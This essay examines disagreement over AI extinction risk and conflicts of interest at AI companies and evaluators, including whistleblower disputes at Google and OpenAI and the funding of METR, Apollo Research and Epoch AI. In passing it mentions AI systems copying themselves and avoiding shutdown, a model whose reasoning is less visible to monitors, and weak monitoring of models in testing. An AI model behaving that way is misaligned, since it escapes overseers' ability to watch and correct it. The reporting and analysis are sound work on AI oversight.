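In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the participants disagreed because they had never properly listened to one another.

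In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave 22 people much more time to try, partly to test the readers' suspicion (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They chose 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and explained their forecasts well, and 11 people they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. They defined this as extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

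| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters and 2 AI experts | 11 AI experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most of the sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts. All participants also had regular video calls with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. Both groups learned to do this well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

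Even the small convergence was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Together with the researchers, they produced about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in depth. A useful question had to have an answer by about 2030. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

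Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering this question would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their likelihood, so a particular answer could change the gap by more.

To show how much participants might learn from one of the better questions, the researchers described an imaginary person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer will be "yes", which would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent. The more likely "no" would raise it only to 29.7 per cent, so even a good question would usually change her estimate little.

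The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants' most informative questions tended to be about research on controlling AI, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI systems would seek power or help to create lethal technologies. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and thought that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for other species.

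Much of the disagreement was about timing. Nearly everyone expected AI to outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as halving the population, within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the median concerned participant. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean an expert is dismissing the danger.

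The study can't measure how employers affect estimates, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose the groups for their views. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also recommended some of the concerned participants. Still, the sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters chosen for their work in the tournament, which suggests that people can reach very low estimates without being paid by an AI developer.

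Two honest people can see the same evidence and end up further apart, so persistent disagreement isn't proof of bias either. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a concerned expert puts it at 25 per cent. Both then learn of a test result that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, the sceptic should move to about 0.3 per cent and the concerned expert to 50 per cent, which roughly doubles the gap between them.

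Bias is still possible, since motivated reasoning can survive many hours of discussion, and Rosenberg and colleagues say it may have contributed. They also found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could be a sign of conformity, like the herding in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but the researchers think it more likely that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

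Stubborn disagreement is common in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34 per cent said that at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24 per cent said neither had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. These scholars had no AI developer or safety donor to please, though many had probably built their careers on the theories they were defending.

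## Speaking from inside an AI company

A few public disputes show what happens to employees who say something their company dislikes, which surveys don't record. These disputes can show that a company has a way to put pressure on its staff, such as a review that can block a paper or a contract that puts someone's shares at risk, but not how often people soften what they say. An employee who quietly deletes a paragraph leaves no public record, and neither does one whose manager reads her complaint and fixes the problem. Most of the best-known cases since 2023 concern OpenAI, perhaps partly because journalists follow the company closely.

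### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

Companies that employ scientists usually review their papers before publication to catch trade secrets and private data. In 2020 Google added a further review for "sensitive topics". According to a Reuters investigation that December, researchers had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis, or software that sorts people by race, gender or politics.

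Reuters saw two versions of a paper about systems that recommend content such as videos. In the draft, the researchers described concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. A senior manager told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they didn't need to hide from the real challenges. In the published version, the researchers wrote that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness, and no longer mentioned Google's products.

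Such drafts are valuable evidence because they show what people wrote before the company objected. They don't quite prove that people softened their claims to satisfy the company, since a reviewer's comments sometimes change an author's mind. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the company supported work on AI ethics and was improving its review process.

Google was by then in a dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected, set other conditions, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired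 her.

Dean said the team had submitted the paper for review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, answered that reviewers had only ever checked his own papers for sensitive material, not for how well they covered earlier work. The paper came out in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Google failed to keep its contents from the public, but its staff had seen that writing such a paper could put a researcher's job at risk.

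In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had searched her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. When a company fires a critic it has accused of mishandling information, outsiders can rarely tell whether the criticism or the alleged mishandling led to the dismissal.

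### A director's academic paper

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, was on OpenAI's board when she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023. They studied costly signals, which are actions that make a promise believable because the sender would lose a lot by faking them. One example favourably compared Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot with the rush that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

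The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner about the paper. He told colleagues that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, and he worried that the paper would harm the company while a federal regulator was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes later reports that Altman had made one director believe, falsely, that another wanted Toner removed.

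The board dismissed Altman that November, he returned within days, and Toner left the board. She and another former director later accused him of lying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, the new directors replied that a law firm's investigation had found that safety concerns did not require a change of leadership. Their reply, as The Decoder reported it, did not address the paper.

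Toner published what she thought rather than softening it. The dispute was more complicated than a company punishing a critic, because a director has duties to the organisation that an outside academic doesn't. Altman could reasonably want a director to raise her criticism with the board first, even if readers of the paper also had good reason to want her honest comparison of the two companies.

### Silence in exchange for shares

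Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or similar rights whose value depends on the value of the company. It vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed.

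Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who later criticised the companies' power over evaluators, refused to sign. Transformer reported that he had given up his equity so he could criticise OpenAI. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million, most of his wealth.

The secrecy clause made it harder for outsiders to interpret silence. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a company and none of them criticises it. Their silence is some evidence that they have no serious complaint if their contracts allow criticism, but almost none if the contracts forbid it. When the contracts are secret, outsiders can't tell which case applies.

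Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he hadn't known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and carried his signature. What he knew is still disputed. OpenAI dropped the provision that month and released former employees from their promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Nobody has established how many people kept quiet because of the threat to their equity.

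Complaints about other terms continued. Press Herald (2024) reported that OpenAI whistleblowers told the US financial regulator in July that the company's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. OpenAI told The Washington Post that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Several senators then questioned the company. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said in Whistleblower Network News that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect. Former employees who were warned about what they may say when they left could well stay cautious after the company withdraws the warning.

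### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked companies to do four things:

- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks.
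- Let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
- Support a culture of open criticism.
- Refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is consistent with a fear of retaliation, although four people are too few to represent the whole company. OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and noted that it already had an anonymous hotline.

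At least one former employee's disclosure corrected a false account. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

Others criticized their company publicly only when they resigned. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and that it was acceptable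 for this to delay releases. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, but the public learned of the dispute only when he left. He may have kept quiet because he still hoped to persuade them, rather than because he feared punishment.

### When research may look like advocacy

Kokotajlo also complained to Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

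People who studied jobs and growth later made a similar complaint. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI could do. In a parting message to colleagues at OpenAI, the economist Tom Cunningham had said that his team felt a tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocacy arm. Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports his complaint that the work had drifted from impartial research towards promoting the company.

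OpenAI rejected this description. A spokesman told Wired that the team did rigorous work on AI's effects, including where disruption might arise, and that the company had broadened its economic research since hiring a chief economist. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world.

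Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it gives economists a reason to avoid problems for which their employer has no solution. Suppose an economist finds that AI has cut the hiring of junior accountants by 10 per cent. If her managers will publish the result only alongside a retraining scheme that takes a year to design, the public learns about the fall a year late, even though nobody has altered the finding.

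The evidence about OpenAI is weaker than the evidence about Google. Wired's sources described a general reluctance, and no one has published a draft that OpenAI blocked or rewrote. Others could count the papers written by the central bankers in Fabo's comparison, but an unwelcome study that an economist never starts leaves no paper to compare.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

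Many AI models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought", which people can read to catch bad behaviour. The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, reported, based on a leak, that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused".

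OpenAI started a leak inquiry within weeks. A Wall Street Journal report, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what followed. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of being the leaker. They found that some of the three had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

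The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
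| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked for her old access to be removed, and opened a sensitive email by mistake |

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni wrote on X that the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

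In their 8 October open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups, because conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier now appeared to be grounds for dismissal.

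OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it would normally keep such matters private. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not its only reason for the dismissals. A spokeswoman said the company had no objection to Wang's email access in itself.

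Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for communicating with METR. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident when it answered Fortune's questions. A written notice might have settled the matter, but the deleted messages can't, because they could have contained a leak or nothing of interest.

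In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin says he thinks OpenAI's reasons for the firings were probably a pretext, because they were weak and different for each person even though OpenAI fired all three at the same time. That is suspicious, but a genuine leak inquiry could also find a different violation by each employee. Balesni has considered a less political explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

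OpenAI's record has made some people less willing to believe it. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said he had earlier annoyed the company by giving its board a memo about poor security. The blogger Zvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side. In early 2026 OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

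Several similar disputes are better evidence of a pattern than one, but they aren't independent confirmation. Safety staff handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they might break information rules more often even at a company that welcomed criticism. A fair test would compare OpenAI's treatment of the researchers with its treatment of other employees who broke the same rules. If a product engineer who used Signal with an outside contact received only a warning, that would support the researchers' account. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

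Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could silence other employees. An employee who can't tell whether her colleagues were dismissed for leaking or for criticising the company has a reason to avoid both. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company. Zvi noted that OpenAI staff had not commented publicly, but they may have kept quiet out of respect for their colleagues' privacy.

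OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Zvi observed that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its later conduct is better evidence of its intentions. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but in November the company signed an agreement with METR and three other evaluators. According to Zvi, the researchers replied that the terms fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

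Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but had not investigated the case themselves.

The same lawmakers, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter about the attack. If that is right, the employees' frank warnings to executives didn't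 reach the public.

### Employees who speak and keep their jobs

Many employees have criticised their companies without losing their jobs. While he worked at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Zvi quotes both remarks. Both men later lost their jobs, but OpenAI insists that their opinions had nothing to do with it and that it had championed their voices. Neel Nanda gave an estimate similar to Balesni's while working at Google DeepMind.

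In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Wang estimated that the full list of nearly 1,400 signatories was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading companies. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed the idea of pacing that September, so the employees had signed before they knew that their bosses would agree.

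This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies routinely suppress alarming opinions. The 394 signatures from OpenAI also contrast with the four current employees who anonymously signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. But the earlier letter accused companies of silencing their staff, while the later one asked the government to slow every company, which would hurt a signatory's employer less than slowing down alone.

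Companies may therefore tolerate warnings about AI in general more easily than criticism of their own products. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, as Wiblin notes, so an Anthropic employee who says something similar isn't contradicting her chief executive. Toner's paper and the disputed research at Google were about particular products or decisions. Yet Pachocki, while still leading OpenAI's research, publicly called the ability to monitor its models "fragile" and said it was getting worse. His seniority may protect him.

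The signatures also don't show what the other 90 per cent or so think. Some may oppose a slowdown, some may never have seen the letter, and others may agree with it but fear for their jobs. A company could compare the promotions and departures of signatories with those of similar colleagues who didn't sign over the next few years. If signatories did no worse, that would be good evidence against retaliation, although the comparison would miss people who were too frightened to sign.

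### How equity affects a safety researcher

Non-disparagement agreements threatened people's equity, but equity can affect someone's judgement even without a threat. Suppose a safety researcher holds vested shares worth $2 million. She thinks a serious warning has a 10 per cent chance of delaying a launch, and a delay would cut the share price by 20 per cent. Giving the warning would cost her an average of $40,000. If she also has $1 million in unvested shares and a 5 per cent chance of losing her job over the warning, that adds another $50,000. On the same assumptions, a chief executive with $2 billion in shares would lose an average of $40 million from the fall in price alone.

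People who worry about AI risk have argued publicly about whether safety staff who join Anthropic should accept such shares. One critic asked a recruit who was joining to work on the character of the company's Claude models why he felt comfortable with equity. The critic thought anyone in such a role should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they concluded further training was unsafe.

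The recruit accepted that the conflict was real. He said that a decision in favour of safety could cost shareholders a lot, especially if it meant dropping out of the race to build advanced AI, and that the company's leaders had the largest conflict. But he wanted money to donate, to support his family and to have more freedom in choosing future work. He decided to take the equity for now and reconsider once he knew the job better.

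Another Anthropic employee thought his equity had very little effect on him. He said he had never noticed himself thinking about its value when he argued for something that would cost the company money, and he had pledged half of it to charity. His friends, his colleagues and even the city he lived in seemed to him much larger sources of bias. A critic replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Murrie's experiment supports that reply, because the forensic psychologists in it didn't recognise their own bias. But Moore's advisers were biased even when they received a flat fee, which supports the employee's emphasis on colleagues and surroundings.

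An employee who gives the money away still has a conflict of interest if he cares about the charities, because a fall in the share price leaves them with less. He argued that his own shares add little to this conflict, because other employees have pledged far more to similar causes, so he would want the company to prosper even if he owned nothing. That supports his decision to keep the shares, but it also means that selling them wouldn't make him independent.

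Equity can also make an employee's warning more credible, because the warning goes against her financial interest. One participant in the argument doubted that this works with the public, because many people assume talk of extinction is good for business. He thought it could work inside the company, where an employee can tell her colleagues that she would lose money along with them.

The recruit also considered paying safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value as their colleagues' shares and salary. Paying them less might drive good researchers who care about money into other work. Staff paid in cash wouldn't lose money when the share price fell, but an employee who earns $1 million a year would still lose that income if the company fired her.

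## How evaluators are funded and how they word findings

Outside evaluators need funding, even if they own no shares in the companies they test. METR relies on donations, Apollo Research charges for its work, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses public money.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What developers provide | Whom it might fear to displease |
|---|---|---|---|
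| METR | Mostly donors | Free access and computing | Donors and developers |
| Apollo Research | Generally whoever commissions the work | Fees and access | Developers, as customers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary access | Ministers and developers |

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. It used to accept gifts from these employees within certain limits. Its supporters include several large foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street, the UK AI Security Institute, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

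METR accepts free access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. It names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them. If an evaluation would cost $300,000 at the normal price, free tokens save METR that money, although they can't be used to pay salaries. Access to an unreleased model is worth more, because METR couldn't buy it anywhere else. Since METR refuses money from developers, it can't lose a fee by offending one, but it can still lose access.

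Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation takes no part in evaluating it. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular finding, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still has a reason to want the next contract.

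Some evaluators also have products to promote. Apollo Research advertises a monitoring tool called Watcher on the same website where it published *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. An evaluator that sold software to a developer it was assessing would have a similar conflict of interest. Apollo's published summary of its rules doesn't mention product sales.

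An evaluator that sells a tool for catching misbehaving AI could also be tempted to overstate the danger, since the tool is easier to sell if people think AI often misbehaves. Ownership can have a similar effect. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds those shares, one of Goodfire's owners could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work.

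The UK institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need fees or gifts. The British government set up the institute's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, and can cut the institute's budget or change its priorities. The institute also works with industry money in one area, the Alignment Project, a research fund it launched in 2025 with backers including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. That money goes to outside researchers, so it isn't payment for a verdict on a model, but the institute now has a reason to keep these companies as partners.

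### Rules on conflicts of interest

METR says it removes conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's policy. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

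The test is sensible, but it relies on METR's staff to imagine how an outsider would react. The forensic psychologists in Murrie's experiment didn't recognise their own bias, so evaluators may be poor judges of how theirs would look. METR could instead give 100 outsiders a report with the disclosure and another 100 the same report without it, then compare how much each group trusts the report.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard to achieve because nobody can evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's help.

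METR and Apollo can also follow AEF-1, the voluntary standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman complains that the 19-page standard is less strict than the one-page policy many medical journals use. AEF-1's employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.

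Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what this misses. The first is the evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic while assessing the company. The second is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its report on GPT-4o before he co-wrote an evaluation of that model for Transluce. The third is Tom Cunningham, the economist who told his OpenAI colleagues that their work was turning into advocacy and later joined METR. METR credits him in a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's conflict checklist doesn't mention his former job.

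A reader who learned of Cunningham's past might expect him to go easy on OpenAI because of old friendships or to be hard on it because he left unhappy. Disclosure wouldn't show which is right, but it would let the reader consider both. The rules may be starting to address such conflicts, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a minimum wait before someone moves between an evaluator and the company it assessed.

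### Epoch AI's late disclosure

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, released a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems, but Epoch didn't say so publicly until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying.

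Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for checking. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on them.

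None of this shows that Epoch made the problems easier for OpenAI or that OpenAI broke its promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 per cent, which was awkward for OpenAI, which had paid for the test. Epoch cautioned that OpenAI might have used more computing power for the original score, and that the model and the set of problems had changed. The late disclosure still did harm, because readers of the original score couldn't take OpenAI's role into account, and some mathematicians might have refused to contribute if they had known about it.

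Epoch AI's *Support us* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI about $26 million between March and October 2026. Readers who worry about safety donors now have a funding figure, which the mathematicians of 2024 lacked.

### The criticism of METR and its donors

In September 2026, Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted every leading AI company to admit. Within days, several critics argued that METR was too close to Anthropic to do the job. Some of their allegations are well documented.

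| Criticism | What is documented |
|---|---|
| Anthropic shares pay for METR | Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares. METR's public list of donors names neither that foundation nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete |
| Anthropic itself pays METR | METR accepts free tokens and access, but says it takes no money |
| METR's staff are friends with AI companies' staff | METR has disclosed "strong social ties" and a shared research centre that hosts some company staff |
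| The same donors pay for alarming journalism | Coefficient Giving has awarded $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which says donors don't control its reporting |
| The same people move between companies, charities and evaluators | METR's founder came from OpenAI, and critics have traced several similar careers |

Bass wrote that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll", which goes well beyond this evidence. Another link, between METR's donors and Anthropic, is better documented than the one he chose. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it, and that fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

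Even so, a donor's shares probably give an evaluator only a weak reason to protect the company. Suppose a foundation holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, the upper limit for Moskovitz's holding, and gives away 5 per cent of their value each year. If a damning report cut the share price by a tenth, the foundation would give $38.5 million less each year, and a nonprofit that received 1 per cent of its grants would lose $385,000 a year. That is far less than the $71 million in new funding commitments that METR had announced over six months, according to Protos. A donor could hurt an evaluator much more by refusing to renew its grant, but nobody has shown that a donor threatened to do so over a report.

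In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) put more weight on personal ties than on money. He argued that METR might have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would usually count as conflicted. He also made two objections that don't depend on personal ties, namely that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The next month, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that METR had six people inside the company.

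METR does not accept money from companies, which answers the charge that Anthropic pays it but not the concern about friendships. METR disclosed those friendships itself, and Gyges credits it for candour. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had also said that people should not consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its early tests were informal pilots. It added that it had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. Amodei's proposal gave METR a far larger role than it had in those pilots.

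Outsiders can't check everything about METR's relationships. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy, from public to tightly restricted, under a policy that covers funding and relations with AI developers (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). An evaluator has good reasons to keep some of this private, such as protecting a donor who wants anonymity, but a reader who suspects a hidden interest can't rule it out from METR's public list.

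Bak-Coleman thinks that arguing about individual donors and employees misses the point. He asks how people would react if the evaluators inspected BP and Shell with money from charities whose donors had invested in oil. They might do honest work, but the public would have little reason to trust them. The comparison is a fair objection to calling METR fully independent. It is weaker as evidence of bias in METR's reports, partly because many of METR's donors fund it out of fear of AI, while the oil donors in his example have no stated wish to find faults.

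A move from a company to an evaluator can also reflect disagreement with the company. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told TIME in 2024 that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests of AI. Her former job ties her to OpenAI, but it doesn't suggest that she would be lenient.

The critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. Gyges fears that METR will be too gentle with Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic itself of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would suit it, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported. Bass thinks the network both inflates the danger of AI and protects Anthropic.

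A critic can call METR captured when it praises Anthropic and alarmist when it warns about AI. Both complaints could be true, because an evaluator can exaggerate the general danger of AI and still excuse a company it is close to. But together they can explain almost any report. To make the theory testable, the critic would have to say in advance what sort of report would disprove it.

### "AI Slows Down Developers"

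METR has given an unusually detailed account of how it chose the wording of one finding. In early 2025 it ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmers could use AI tools. The main result, given in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), was that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them about 24 per cent of the time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 per cent.

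METR expected many people to see only the main chart, so the chart's title mattered. METR considered three kinds of title, as it explained in a note that August.

| Title | Reason to use it | Reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| The title of the paper, which mentioned only "measuring the impact" of AI | It favours no interpretation | Readers would invent their own summary, with less knowledge of the study |
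| "Developers Overestimate Speedup" | The evidence for this was stronger and more likely to hold elsewhere | It hides the fact that AI slowed these developers down |
| "AI Slows Down Developers" | It states an effect that METR measured and trusted | People might think AI is useless to all programmers |

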